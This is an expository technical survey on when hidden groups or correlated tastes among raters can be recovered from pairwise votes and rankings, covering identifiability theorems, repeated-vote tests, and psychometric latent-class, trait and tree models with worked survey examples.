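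## Proofs of when hidden groups of raters can be recovered

Anonymous votes do not determine how strongly raters feel, and they can also fail to determine whether raters form opposing groups. For example, the two six-option populations from Haghtalab and colleagues have the same win rate for every pair, which is easy to check by hand.

### Two populations, one set of win rates

In the polarised population, 60% of users rank the options alphabetically and 40% in reverse, so every pair splits 60–40. The mixed population has these ten equally common rankings, each from best to worst:

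| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| abcfde | cbdfea | cdafbe | aebfdc | bedfac | adefcb | adefbc | bcefad | bcefda | acdfeb |

In the mixed population, *a* is above *b* in rankings 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 10, which is 60% of users. Similarly, *b* is above *c* in rankings 1, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and *d* is above *e* in rankings 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 10. Since *f* is always fourth, the other five options share the 30 places above it. Each has six of those places, so each is above *f* for 60% of users. The remaining pairs also split 60–40.

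A second vote from each user would distinguish the populations. Suppose everyone votes on *a* against *b* and on *e* against *f*. In the polarised population, users who prefer *a* to *b* always prefer *e* to *f*, and users who prefer *b* to *a* always prefer *f* to *e*. In the mixed population, only 40% of users follow this pattern (rankings 2, 4, 6 and 7). Anonymous single votes don't show which answers came from the same person. Haghtalab and colleagues use the example to argue for leaderboards that reserve high places for the favourites of large minorities.

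### The two-group theorem and what it assumes

It might seem to follow that anonymous votes can never reveal groups. Yet Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, prove that they generically can, if there are two groups and at least five options. Let a share $p$ of raters have the scores $u$ and the rest have the scores $v$. The pooled win rates are

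$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = p\,\sigma(u_i - u_j) + (1-p)\,\sigma(v_i - v_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the Bradley-Terry curve. The theorem is that, outside a set of measure zero, only one choice of $p$, $u$ and $v$ reproduces all these win rates, apart from swapping the names of the two groups.

The theorem and the six-option example are compatible because the theorem assumes exactly two groups, each voting by the Bradley-Terry formula, and the mixed population doesn't meet that assumption. An analyst who fits two groups to its votes anyway can reproduce them as closely as desired with two opposite camps whose scores are very far apart. The fit would look excellent, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the users are polarised.

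Recovering the groups depends mostly on assuming that the Bradley-Terry formula holds within each one. Without that assumption, a pooled win rate of 60% for a pair could come from two equal-sized groups with rates of 70% and 50%, or 80% and 40%, and the analyst could choose a different split for every pair. Five options form ten pairs, so each group would have ten unknown win rates. Under the formula, each group has only four unknown score differences, and choosing the split for one pair restricts the choices for others.

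With two groups and $n$ options, there are $2n-1$ unknowns, because each group has $n-1$ free scores and the size of the first group is also unknown. Each pair's win rate supplies one equation, which gives $n(n-1)/2$ equations. Five is the smallest number of options for which there are at least as many equations as unknowns.

| Options | Unknowns | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 |
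| 5 | 9 | 10 |
| 6 | 11 | 15 |

With four options, there are fewer equations than unknowns, so a continuous range of two-group populations fits the same votes. Five options give enough equations, but that doesn't prove the groups can be recovered, because some equations might follow from the others.

To rule that out, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the equations as polynomials in the weights $e^{u_i}$ and $e^{v_i}$. Under conditions that hold here, such a system has the same number of solutions for all parameter values outside a set of measure zero, so a single suitable test case is enough. They used weights of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for one group and 1, 8, 9, 3, 2 for the other, with 30% of raters in the first. Using computer algebra, they found exactly two solutions, the true population and the same population with the groups' names swapped. Once the groups have been identified from five options,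 each additional option's two weights generically follow from linear equations.

### Populations that the theorem leaves out

Fang and colleagues distinguish generic identifiability from strict identifiability, which allows no exceptions. Zhao and Xia prove in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) that pairwise votes never strictly identify two Bradley-Terry groups, however many options there are. In their counterexample, one option differs from the others, which every rater finds equally good.

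Votes between the other options then split evenly, and the special option has the same win rate against each of them, so that win rate is the only informative number in the votes. If it is 60%, half of the raters might choose the special option 50% of the time and the other half 70%, or the figures could be 40% and 80%. Adding more options that tie with the others would not help.

Another exception matters more for the 60% puzzle. Suppose 60% of raters have the scores $u$ and 40% have exactly the opposite scores, $-u$. Write $t$ for the first camp's score gap on some pair. Because $\sigma(-t) = 1 - \sigma(t)$, the pooled win rate is

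$$0.6\,\sigma(t) + 0.4\,\sigma(-t) = 0.4 + 0.2\,\sigma(t) = 0.2\,\sigma(t) + 0.8 \times \tfrac12$$

The right-hand side describes a population in which 20% of raters have the scores $u$ and the other 80% toss a coin at every vote. It also describes a single group of identical raters who each toss a coin in 80% of their votes and otherwise vote according to $u$. The equation holds for every pair and for any number of options. Two opposed camps therefore produce the same anonymous votes as one very noisy group with no systematic disagreement.

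Zhang and colleagues give a related example of two populations that both split 50–50 on every pair. In one, half of the raters like both of the first two options and the other half dislike both. In the other, half like the first option and dislike the second, and the other half do the opposite. They regard such cases as pathological and suggest that analysts might reasonably assume they don't occur.

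Exactly opposite scores are unlikely in real data, but camps with nearly opposite scores produce nearly the same votes as the noisy group, so an analyst with a finite sample may be unable to tell the two apart. A guarantee that holds only "generically" is therefore of little use to anyone who suspects polarisation. The theorem doesn't conflict with the proof by Shirali and colleagues that no method of a broad class can estimate the variance of raters' utilities from anonymous votes, because they require a method to work for every population, including the exceptions that "generically" leaves out.

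### Small score gaps hide the groups

Recovery is also fragile away from these exceptions, because the Bradley-Terry curve is almost straight near its middle:

$$\sigma(t) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{t}{4} - \tfrac{t^3}{48} + \dots$$

When the score gaps are small, the cubic term is close to zero, and the pooled win rate is about one half plus a quarter of the average gap. Average gaps add up along a chain just as one rater's gaps do, so a single list of averaged scores fits almost perfectly. Any evidence of groups is in the cubic term.

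For example, suppose half of the raters score A 0.6 above B and B 0.6 above C, while the other half score A 0.2 below B and B 0.2 below C. The two halves rank the options in opposite orders. The first half choose A over B in 64.6% of votes, and the second half do so in 45.0%. The pooled win rate is 54.8% for A over B and the same for B over C. From these rates, the chain rule predicts a pooled win rate of 59.5% for A over C, but the actual rate is 58.5%.

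Detecting this one-point misfit at two standard errors, a common threshold, takes about 28,000 votes on each of the three pairs. If all the gaps are half as large, the misfit falls to 0.14 points, and detecting it takes about 1.4 million votes per pair. Arena's Text leaderboard averages only about 100 votes per possible pair. An analyst can combine evidence from many pairs, but each contributes very little.

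Even a clear misfit would not establish that there is more than one group of raters, because a single group whose noise follows a curve that flattens slightly sooner than the Bradley-Terry curve could produce the same three win rates. To infer groups from the misfit, an analyst would have to know the shape of raters' noise to within about one percentage point, but developers chose the Bradley-Terry curve mainly for convenience.

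Identifiability theorems don't address any of this, because they start from the exact win rates. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a practical number of votes and a practical amount of computation would be enough to recover two groups. In simulations in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), the fitting method recovered the true parameters in most settings, but failed when noise dominated or when there were many groups with highly correlated scores. We would expect highly correlated scores if raters agree about most options and differ on a few.

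### Three or more groups

Zhang and colleagues' theorem covers only two groups. With $k$ groups and $n$ options there are $kn - 1$ unknowns, so three groups would need at least seven options, which give 21 equations for 20 unknowns. But no one has proved that seven are enough, and Fang and colleagues note that many cases remain open.

Some populations with three groups cannot be recovered from pairwise votes. *Sharp analysis of EM for learning mixtures of pairwise differences* (2023) considers richer data, in which each comparison reveals the exact difference between the rater's scores for the two items. Even with these data, pairwise comparisons cannot in general identify three equally large groups.

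For example, suppose every chatbot has one of three styles and the raters form three equal groups. In the first population, each group dislikes a different style and is indifferent between the other two. In the second, each group favours a different style and is indifferent between the other two. For any two chatbots with different styles, both populations have one group that leans towards the first chatbot, one that leans equally far towards the second, and one that is indifferent.

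The two populations therefore produce identical votes, whatever curve links scores to votes, even if the chatbots also differ in a quality that everyone values equally. If a company offered a single style, two thirds of raters in the first population would like it as much as any other style, but only one third in the second would.

These populations have a special symmetry, so they do not rule out generic identifiability for three groups. In the *MoPLEx* experiments, however, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on synthetic comparisons from two to four groups and checked whether it assigned new comparisons to the right group. With pairwise votes from three or four groups, its assignments were no better than random guesses.

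### What a second vote adds

The earlier test for the 60% puzzle, in which each rater votes twice on the same pair, needs no Bradley-Terry curve. The middle row of this table adds a population between the two extremes:

| Population | Two votes by one rater agree | Votes by two different raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| Every rater leans 60–40 towards A | 52% | 52% |
| Two thirds lean 80–20 towards A, one third 80–20 towards B | 68% | 52% |
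| 60% always choose A, 40% always choose B | 100% | 52% |

In the middle row, each rater repeats a choice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, whichever way that rater leans. In all three rows, votes by different raters agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, because this depends only on the pooled win rate.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that the gap between the two agreement rates measures the persistent part of the disagreement. Let $\pi$ be a rater's own probability of choosing A. Then

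$$P(\text{same rater agrees}) - P(\text{different raters agree}) = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(\pi)$$

where the variance is taken across raters. The 16-point gap in the middle row corresponds to a variance of 0.08. As before, a rater's two votes must be independent given that rater's leaning.

This kind of evidence requires far fewer votes than a misfit in pooled votes. With 100 raters who each vote twice, the standard error of the agreement rate is about 5 points, so 68% would stand out from 52%. In the earlier example with small score gaps, about 2,700 raters who each vote twice on A and B would be enough to detect the disagreement at two standard errors. The chain-rule test needed 28,000 votes on each of three pairs and depended on assuming the right curve.

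Having each rater vote twice on the same pair also distinguishes exactly opposite camps from random voting. Suppose the pair's score gap is very large. If 60% of raters belong to one camp and 40% to the other, every rater's two votes agree. If 20% of raters have firm scores and 80% toss a coin, the two votes agree 60% of the time. If all raters are identical and toss a coin in 80% of their votes, the two votes agree 52% of the time.

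Two votes from each rater show how widely the leanings vary, but not the shape of their distribution. An agreement rate of 68% would also arise if a third of raters always chose A and two thirds leaned 60–40 towards B, in which case no camp would strongly prefer B. A third vote would help to separate the two cases, since 34.4% of raters would choose A all three times if there were two 80–20 camps, compared with 37.6% in the other case.

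Repeated forced choices also cannot distinguish a rater who wavers between two real preferences from one who has no preference and picks at random. Saravanan and colleagues show that if A wins 60% of forced votes, up to 80% of those votes could come from people with no preference. Letting raters abstain or declare a tie reveals this share directly, but measuring the variance between raters also requires repeated votes. In the paper's simulations, a rule that used only anonymous forced votes barely beat chance at distinguishing pairs with stable disagreement, pairs with only noise, and pairs with no real preference.

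### Several votes per rater on different pairs

Raters don't have to see the same pair twice if analysts can link their votes on different pairs. Oh and Shah (2014), in *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data*, analyse data in which each rater belongs to one of $r$ hidden groups and votes on a few randomly chosen pairs. Let $P_{ka}$ be the margin by which group $a$ prefers one option in pair $k$ to the other, so that a win rate of 80% is a margin of 0.6. If $q_a$ is the group's share of raters and each vote counts as +1 or −1, the average product of one rater's votes on pairs $k$ and $m$ is

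$$\sum_a q_a P_{ka} P_{ma}$$

If everyone voted with the pooled margins, the average product of a rater's votes on two different pairs would equal the product of the pooled margins for those pairs, so any difference is evidence of groups. Products of three votes have an analogous formula. Oh and Shah's algorithm estimates the two-vote and three-vote averages, finds the group sizes and margins that would produce them, and converts each group's margins into scores.

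The example with three chatbot styles shows why products of three votes can be necessary. In one population each group of raters dislikes one style, and in the other each group favours one. Suppose the chatbots are equally good apart from style, and raters always act on their likes and dislikes and toss a coin when indifferent. Each rater compares one chatbot in the first style with two in the second and one in the third. For any two of these votes, the chatbot in the first style wins both equally often in the two populations, but it wins all three 25% of the time in the population with dislikes and 33% of the time in the other.

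Oh and Shah's guarantee has three conditions. First, no group's list of margins may be a weighted sum of the other groups' lists. Second, raters must see enough pairs, and the differences between groups must be spread over many of them. Third, the pairs must link all the options together, directly or through chains. The first condition excludes the exactly opposite camps and the three-style populations. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so other methods might still recover the groups when a condition fails.

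When the groups are of similar size and differ enough, the number of raters needed is on the order of

$$r^{3.5}\, n^3 (\log n)^4$$

provided that $r$ is much smaller than $n^{2/7}$. The requirement grows polynomially, which was the main point of the theorem, but it grows quickly. Twice as many groups need about 11 times as many raters, and twice as many options need more than 8 times as many. With 427 options, $n^{2/7}$ is 5.6, so the guarantee covers only very few groups. Each rater can contribute just a handful of votes, as long as the data show which votes belong together.

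### Choices among three or more options

Someone who ranks three options answers three pairwise questions at once, so larger menus can reveal links between preferences without repeated visits. They don't reveal everything. Oh and Shah give an example with two populations of two equally large groups:

- one group ranks *a, b, c, d* and the other *b, a, d, c*;
- one group ranks *b, a, c, d* and the other *a, b, d, c*.

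The two populations differ only in whether people who prefer *a* to *b* also prefer *c* to *d*. Every menu of three omits one of the four options, so rankings of three options have the same distribution in both populations. Rankings of all four options distinguish the populations, and so do pairs of votes linked to the same rater, one on *a* against *b* and one on *c* against *d*.

For two groups that rank or choose by the Plackett-Luce model, the theory is fairly complete. Zhang and colleagues prove that choices from menus of three generically identify the groups if there are at least four options. Exceptions remain at that menu size, but Zhao and Xia show that any of the following types of data removes them:

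- each rater's top three options, in order;
- each rater's top two, in order, together with pairwise votes;
- choices from menus of two, three and four;
- complete rankings of menus of four.

Identifying more groups requires longer rankings. Li and colleagues, building on earlier theory, state that rankings of length $m$ do not strictly identify $k$ groups when $m \le 2k - 1$. Rankings must therefore include at least four options for two groups, six for three, and eight for four. In their synthetic test, longer rankings allowed the model to find the true groups. Few annotators would rank eight long answers, so Li and colleagues lengthen the rankings by adding machine-generated answers at the bottom. The raters do not judge these added answers. Li and colleagues assume that they belong below the existing ones, and when they checked this assumption with ranking models, more than 81% of the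 generated answers scored lower.

Identifiability results can cover more groups if they allow exceptions. Fang and colleagues report a 2016 result by Zhao and colleagues for raters who rank all $n$ options, where $n$ is at least six. It guarantees generic identifiability for up to $\lfloor (n-2)/2 \rfloor!$ groups. For ten options, that is 24 groups, whereas strict identifiability already fails for six.

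### Correlated utilities instead of groups

Raters may not fall into distinct groups at all. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, assume that raters' utilities follow a multivariate normal distribution. The utilities can be correlated, so someone who values one option highly may also tend to value a similar one. Under this model,

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{s_{ij}}\right)$$

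where $\mu_i$ is the average utility of option $i$, $s_{ij}$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. A pairwise win rate fixes only the ratio of $\mu_i - \mu_j$ to $s_{ij}$. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that with three or more options, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations always fit the same win rates. If all the averages are equal, for instance, every pair splits 50–50 regardless of the correlations.

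Choices from menus of three break the deadlock. Suppose three options have equal averages and almost everyone values the first two alike. The first two then share the same supporters, so the third option wins about half of the three-way choices, as the car does against the two buses. With independent utilities and equal spreads, each option would win a third. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that three-way data determine all the averages and correlations, up to the arbitrary zero point and scale. They combine best-of-three choices with pairwise votes through the identity

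$$P(i > j > k) = P(j > k) - P(j \text{ is best of the three})$$

which gives the probability of every ranking of three options. The four-option example from Oh and Shah is no counterexample, because its utilities don't follow a normal distribution. As in the two-group theorem, the assumed form of the model supplies information that the votes lack.

To reach an accuracy of $\varepsilon$, their estimator needs on the order of $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ three-way rankings, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no method can improve on this dependence on $n$ and $\varepsilon$. The guarantee also includes a factor of $\gamma^{-24}$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest probability of any ordering of three options. Three options have six orderings, so $\gamma$ is at most 1/6 and the factor is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁸. The theorem shows how the number of rankings needed grows, but this factor is too large for the theorem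 to give a usable estimate of that number.

In experiments, each model received a user's ranking of four options and predicted which of two others the user preferred. On simulated data with equal averages and strong correlations, a model trained on pairwise votes was right 50% of the time, and one trained on best-of-three choices was right 79%.

The gains on real data were smaller. For people who had ranked the same ten kinds of sushi, accuracy was 65% with pairwise training, 68% with best-of-three training, and 66% with a model without correlations. On one set of Netflix film ratings, pairwise training reached 56%, and both best-of-three training and the model without correlations reached 61%. Most of the predictable variation in these data came from differences in average popularity.

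Correlations mattered more for choosing a menu. The best two kinds of sushi to offer were fatty tuna and ordinary tuna under the model without correlations, but sea urchin and ordinary tuna under the best-of-three model. Sea urchin divides opinion and appeals to people who care less for tuna.

Chidambaram and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about the data used to train language models. They found that binary preferences are generally not enough to recover hidden differences between raters, but that preferences among three answers can be, according to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026).

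Even with larger menus, anonymous choices can show that judgements come in two clusters, but not that the clusters consist of different people. Suppose every user in the polarised six-option population, instead of belonging to a camp, chose the alphabetical ranking with probability 60% and the reverse ranking with probability 40% each time they answered. The distribution of anonymous choices from any menu, and even of complete rankings, would be the same as before. Only further votes by the same person on comparable tasks can show whether that person's preference is stable.

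| Data | What they identify | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Single anonymous pairwise votes | Each pair's win rate; generically also two Bradley-Terry groups, given five or more options | Whether there are exactly two such groups; a general answer for three or more |
| Two votes by one rater on the same pair | How much raters' leanings vary on that pair | The form of the distribution, such as how many camps there are |
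| Three or more linked votes per rater on different pairs | Each group's size and scores, if Oh and Shah's conditions hold | Some symmetric populations |
| Pairwise votes with an option to abstain | The share of judgements with no preference | How much of the remaining split is stable |
| Anonymous choices from menus of two and three | Averages and correlations of normally distributed utilities; generically also two Plackett-Luce groups, given four or more options | Some populations with fixed rankings; whether a rater would answer the same way again |
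| Anonymous rankings of menus of four | Two Plackett-Luce groups, without exceptions | Larger numbers of groups in some cases; whether a rater would answer the same way again |

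## Psychometric studies of judges who make many comparisons

Unlike public leaderboards, psychologists and survey researchers usually know which answers came from the same person, and they often know something about that person. A rater in one of their studies might compare every pair of six options, which makes 15 votes, or rank all six at once.

The models in this field let scores vary between raters. Some relate the variation to recorded traits such as age, using either a formula or a tree that splits raters into groups. Others attribute it to unrecorded differences between raters, which they represent with hidden classes of raters or with a continuous spread, called a random effect.

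### Scores that depend on recorded traits

In the simplest trait model, a rater's score for an option is a base score plus an adjustment for each trait:

$$u_{ra} = u_a + \sum_k x_{rk}\, g_{ka}$$

Here $x_{rk}$ is the value of trait $k$ for rater $r$, and $g_{ka}$ is how much that trait raises the score of option $a$. Each rater's votes follow the Bradley-Terry formula with that rater's scores. Raters with the same traits have the same scores, so the model doesn't need several votes per rater.

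Dittrich, Hatzinger and Katzenbeisser (1998), in *Modelling the effect of subject-specific covariates in paired comparison studies*, applied a model of this kind to 303 first-year students at Vienna's business university. The students compared six European universities as places to study abroad and could declare a tie. The survey accidentally omitted the Paris–Milan pair for 91 of them. The rankings were "dramatically different" for different groups of students. London was by far the most popular overall (Dittrich and Hatzinger, 2009, *Paired Comparisons Models and Applications*), but other universities did better among students who spoke the local language, and students with full-time jobs preferred the Latin cities.

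Casalicchio, Tutz and Schauberger (2015), in *Subject-specific Bradley–Terry–Luce models with implicit variable selection*, refitted the data with eight traits. One university serves as the zero point and each trait can adjust the other five, so there are 8 × 5 = 40 possible adjustments. Their procedure starts with none and repeatedly strengthens whichever one most improves the fit. When all 40 were considered separately, it kept 14. The last two columns below apply the result to two women who don't study commerce, have no full-time job and don't plan to take an international degree.

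| University | Share of all votes (ties count half) | Score for a student good at English, French, Spanish and Italian | Score for a student good at English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 75% | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| Paris | 57% | 1.11 | −0.12 |
| Barcelona | 47% | 1.79 | 0.57 |
| St. Gallen | 46% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Milan | 43% | 1.83 | 0.26 |
| Stockholm | 32% | 0 | 0 |

Milan is fifth in the pooled order but level with London and Barcelona for students who speak all four languages. The standard errors are about 0.2, so the order of those three is uncertain. Paris is second in the pooled order but last for students who speak only English. Having a full-time job adds 1.36 to Paris's score, about 1 to Milan's and Barcelona's, and nothing to London's.

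A trait model can detect differences only along recorded traits. Casalicchio and colleagues simulated 200 raters whose tastes depended on eight traits, then deleted four from the data. Their procedure still detected between 79% and 100% of the remaining effects, but errors grew much more in the base scores than in the trait effects.

The formula also adds up the effects of separate traits. If studying commerce makes Paris more attractive only to students who speak French, the formula will miss this unless the analyst adds a term for that combination.

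### Trees that split raters by traits

A tree finds such combinations automatically. In *Accounting for Individual Differences in Bradley-Terry Models by Means of Recursive Partitioning*, Strobl, Wickelmaier and Zeileis (2011) first fit a single Bradley-Terry model to all raters, then check whether it suits everyone equally well.

The check uses a deviation for each rater and option. In a forced choice, this is the number of times the rater chose the option minus the number the pooled scores predict. If the scores predict 3 wins out of 5 for an option and a rater chooses it all 5 times, the deviation is +2. Because the pooled fit matches each option's total wins, the deviations for each option sum to zero across all raters.

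The algorithm then sorts the raters by a trait, such as age, and keeps a running total of their deviations. If taste is unrelated to age, the total fluctuates around zero. If younger raters like an option more than older ones do, the total rises across the younger raters and falls back across the older ones. A statistical test checks whether the total moves further from zero than chance would allow, with a correction for testing several traits.

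If at least one trait passes the test, the algorithm takes the one with the strongest evidence and tries every possible cut-off. For each cut-off, it fits a separate Bradley-Terry model to the votes on each side, and it keeps the cut-off at which the two models together make the votes most probable. It then repeats the procedure within each group until no trait passes or the groups become too small.

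Strobl and colleagues demonstrate this with 192 people who compared all 15 pairs of photographs of the six finalists in the television contest *Germany's Next Topmodel*. The algorithm first split the raters at age 52, a cut-off nobody had chosen in advance. It then separated the younger raters who had watched the season regularly from those who had not, and divided the second group by gender.

The results use "worths", which are the values of $e^{u}$ rescaled to sum to 1, so the odds between two options equal the ratio of their worths. Among the 35 younger viewers, Hana had a worth of 0.39 and Barbara, who won the contest, had 0.19, so the odds were about 2 to 1 for Hana. Among the 30 raters over 52, Barbara led Hana by 0.26 to 0.15.

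The same method divided the Vienna students into five groups:

| Group | Students | Highest worths |
|---|---|---|
| Good Italian and Spanish | 8 | Barcelona 0.43, London 0.21 |
| Good Italian, poor Spanish | 41 | London 0.43, Milan 0.34 |
| Poor Italian, good French, studying commerce | 60 | Paris 0.42, London 0.33 |
| Poor Italian, good French, other subjects | 105 | London 0.40, Paris 0.23 |
| Poor Italian and French | 89 | London 0.41, Barcelona and St. Gallen 0.16 each |

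London ranks first in groups containing 235 of the 303 students, so the pooled winner suits most of them. The pooled order is less accurate below first place, since Milan is fifth overall but a close second for 41 students. The tree splits by subject only among French speakers with poor Italian, whereas the trait formula raises Paris's score by 0.74 for every commerce student.

Each split in a tree leaves fewer raters for the next test, and the first group's scores are based on only eight people. A tree also has to represent a gradual change with age as a series of steps. Baldassarre, Dusseldorp and colleagues, in *The Bradley–Terry Regression Trunk Approach for Modeling Preference Data with Small Trees*, combine the two approaches by adding a small tree to a formula that already contains each trait's separate effect.

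### Random effects for unrecorded differences

Raters with identical recorded traits can still disagree. A random-effects model gives each rater a personal deviation from the average score of each option, $u_{ra} = u_a + \delta_{ra}$. Estimating every deviation separately would take many votes per rater, so the analyst assumes that the deviations follow a distribution, often a normal one, and estimates how wide it is. The probability of one rater's votes is then an average over all the deviations that the rater might have:

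$$P(\text{votes of rater } r) = \int \Big[\prod_{\text{pairs}} P(\text{vote} \mid u + \delta)\Big]\, g(\delta)\, d\delta$$

The product inside the integral separates disagreement from noise because it uses the same $\delta$ for all of a rater's votes. Raters who keep favouring the same options against the majority are therefore evidence of a wide distribution of $\delta$.

Suppose the gap between A and B varies across raters with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. About 31% of raters are then more likely to choose B. A rater with the average gap chooses A 73% of the time, but A's pooled win rate is 65%, so a pooled fit gives a gap of about 0.6.

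With six options the integral has five dimensions and is slow to compute, and tastes may not follow a normal curve. For these reasons, Francis, Dittrich and Hatzinger (2010), in *Modeling heterogeneity in ranked responses by nonparametric maximum likelihood*, replace the curve with a small number of points, each with its own scores and share of raters, which gives a latent-class model. The theory of such rater-level models lags behind their use. Fang and colleagues leave rater effects out of most of their survey because many of the statistical foundations "remain largely open".

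### Fitting a latent-class model step by step

In a latent-class Bradley-Terry model, class $k$ contains a share $q_k$ of the raters and has its own list of scores. If analysts knew who belonged to which class, they could fit each class separately, and if they knew the scores, they could work out who probably belonged where. The usual method, the EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm, alternates between the two:

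1. Choose the number of classes and give each one a starting share and starting scores, often at random.
2. For each rater, calculate the probability $L_{rk}$ of all that rater's votes under the scores of each class. The probability that the rater belongs to class $k$ is $w_{rk} = q_k L_{rk} / \sum_j q_j L_{rj}$.
3. Set each class's share to the average of these probabilities. Then refit its scores to everyone's votes, with each rater's votes weighted by $w_{rk}$. A rater who is 80% likely to be in class 1 contributes 0.8 of each vote to that class.
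4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the fit barely improves.

The votes never become less probable from one round to the next, so the procedure climbs steadily towards a best fit.

A survey in which 2,262 Germans ranked four political goals illustrates the second step. The goals were maintaining order, giving people more say in government, fighting rising prices and protecting free speech. Marcel Croon published a latent-class analysis of the rankings in 1989, and *Globally Homogenous Mixture Components and Local Heterogeneity of Rank Data* (Choulakian, 2016) gives the data and Croon's estimates. The percentages in the last column come from applying the Plackett-Luce formula, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer rankings, to those estimates.

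| Class | Share | Order of the goals | Prefer prices to order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.9% | prices, order, say, speech | 76% |
| 2 | 32.6% | order, prices, say, speech | 13% |
| 3 | 22.5% | say, speech, prices, order | 66% |

The pooled Borda scores are 68% for prices, 66% for order, 37% for more say in government and 29% for free speech, so the pooled ranking matches that of the largest class. More say in government comes first in class 3 but third in the pooled ranking. Overall, 53% of respondents ranked prices above order. In Croon's model, this figure is the average of three groups with clear and conflicting leanings, although it looks like near-indifference.

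The most common answer ranked prices first, then order, say and speech. This ranking has a probability of 28% in class 1, 6% in class 2 and 2% in class 3. Weighting these probabilities by the class shares gives a respondent with this ranking an 84% chance of belonging to class 1, 13% for class 2 and 3% for class 3.

Other answers are less informative. The 48 people who ranked "say" first, followed by "order", "prices" and "speech", have chances of 19%, 41% and 40% of belonging to classes 1, 2 and 3. Assigning everyone to their most likely class would put all 48 in class 2, although most of them probably belong elsewhere. Even if Croon's model is exactly right, this rule would place only about 76% of all respondents correctly, because one ranking of four goals gives little information about a person.

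### Local optima and interchangeable labels

The EM algorithm can stop at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves even though a better one exists elsewhere. Analysts therefore run it many times from different starting values. Francis and colleagues used 50 sets for each number of classes and each set of traits, and reported the best result. More runs reduce the chance of missing the best solution, but they can't prove that it was found.

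The class labels are also arbitrary. Renaming the classes doesn't change the probability of the votes, so "class 1" in one run may be "class 3" in the next. An analyst who averages class 1 over several runs or resampled data sets must first match the classes by their scores, or the average may blend different groups.

A third problem is that the basic EM calculation makes the error bars too narrow, because it treats the estimated class probabilities as known. In one case that Francis and colleagues report, correcting for this raised the standard error of an age effect from 0.013 to 0.019.

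### Choosing the number of classes

Adding a class never makes the best fit worse, so analysts need a penalty for complexity. The most common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), $-2\ln L + p \ln N$, where $L$ is the probability of the data under the fitted model, $p$ is the number of parameters and $N$ measures the amount of data. Analysts choose the model with the lowest BIC.

Francis and colleagues applied this to a 2001 survey in which 12,216 Europeans ranked six sources of information about science. They treated each ranking as 15 consistent pairwise votes. Their BIC values were:

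| Classes | Without age and sex | With age and sex |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21,406 | 18,100 |
| 2 | 12,650 | 11,060 |
| 3 | 10,451 | 9,428 |
| 4 | 10,035 | 9,252 |
| 5 | 9,830 | 9,187 |
| 6 | 9,716 | **9,170** |
| 7 | **9,674** | 9,182 |
| 8 | 9,693 | 9,212 |

With age and sex in the model, adding a sixth class improves the fit term of the BIC by 62 points and raises the penalty by 43. Adding a seventh improves the fit term by only 31 and raises the penalty by the same amount, so the best number of classes is six. Without age and sex, it is seven, although the paper's text describes the BIC as still falling at eight. Under the Akaike information criterion, which has a lighter penalty of 2 points per parameter, eight classes would score better than six even with age and sex included.

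A model with two hidden classes and no recorded traits fit far better than one with age and sex but no classes (12,650 against 18,100), so age and sex left most of the disagreement unexplained. Francis and colleagues chose these two traits as an illustration and left out others, such as education and country. Some of the better fit may have another cause, since extra classes can also compensate for a wrong formula within each class.

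In the pooled data, 60% of respondents put television in their top two, 37% newspapers and magazines, 27% radio, 20% school or university, 20% scientific magazines and 17% the internet. Television also led in four of the six classes. Those four held about 75% of respondents and differed mainly in which sources came next. In another class, with 18% of respondents, scientific magazines and school or university were the top two in all but the youngest age group. The last class, with 7%, ranked school or university first and television second.

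Class membership also varied by country. Italians were overrepresented in the class that favoured academic sources, and Austrians and Germans were overrepresented in the largest class, which favoured television and radio. A hidden class may therefore partly stand in for a trait that the analyst left out of the model.

### Real groups or slices of a continuum

Francis and colleagues say their classes may be real subpopulations or points that approximate a continuous spread of tastes. In the second case, the individual classes have no meaning of their own. A good fit doesn't show which interpretation is correct.

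Suppose raters' probabilities of choosing A over B are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and each rater votes three times on that pair. A quarter of raters will choose A three times, a quarter twice, a quarter once and a quarter never. Two equally sized groups of raters, one choosing A 78.9% of the time and the other 21.1%, would produce the same split, so an analyst could find two groups in a population that has none.

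A fourth vote distinguishes these two cases. In the continuous population, 20% of raters split their four votes evenly, compared with 16.7% in the two-class population, and about 600 raters would be enough to detect the difference at two standard errors. But adding a third class would make the populations match exactly again. $K$ classes can reproduce any continuous spread on one pair as long as each rater votes on it at most $2K-1$ times.

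The German survey shows how much the groups can depend on the method. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart had predicted that respondents would be "materialists", who give priority to maintaining order and fighting rising prices, "postmaterialists", who give priority to having more say in government and protecting free speech, or a mix of the two. Under his own classification rule, 53% of the sample are materialist, 8% are postmaterialist and 40% are mixed.

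Croon's model has two materialist classes, the larger of which puts prices first, and no mixed class. Lee and Yu's later model also has two materialist classes, but the larger puts order first. Lee and Yu concluded that Inglehart's theory didn't suit Germany. Choulakian applied a geometric method to the same 2,262 rankings, found 71% materialists, 20% postmaterialists and 8% mixed, and concluded that the data support the theory. The identifiability proofs are of little use here, because rankings of four options do not strictly identify three Plackett-Luce groups.

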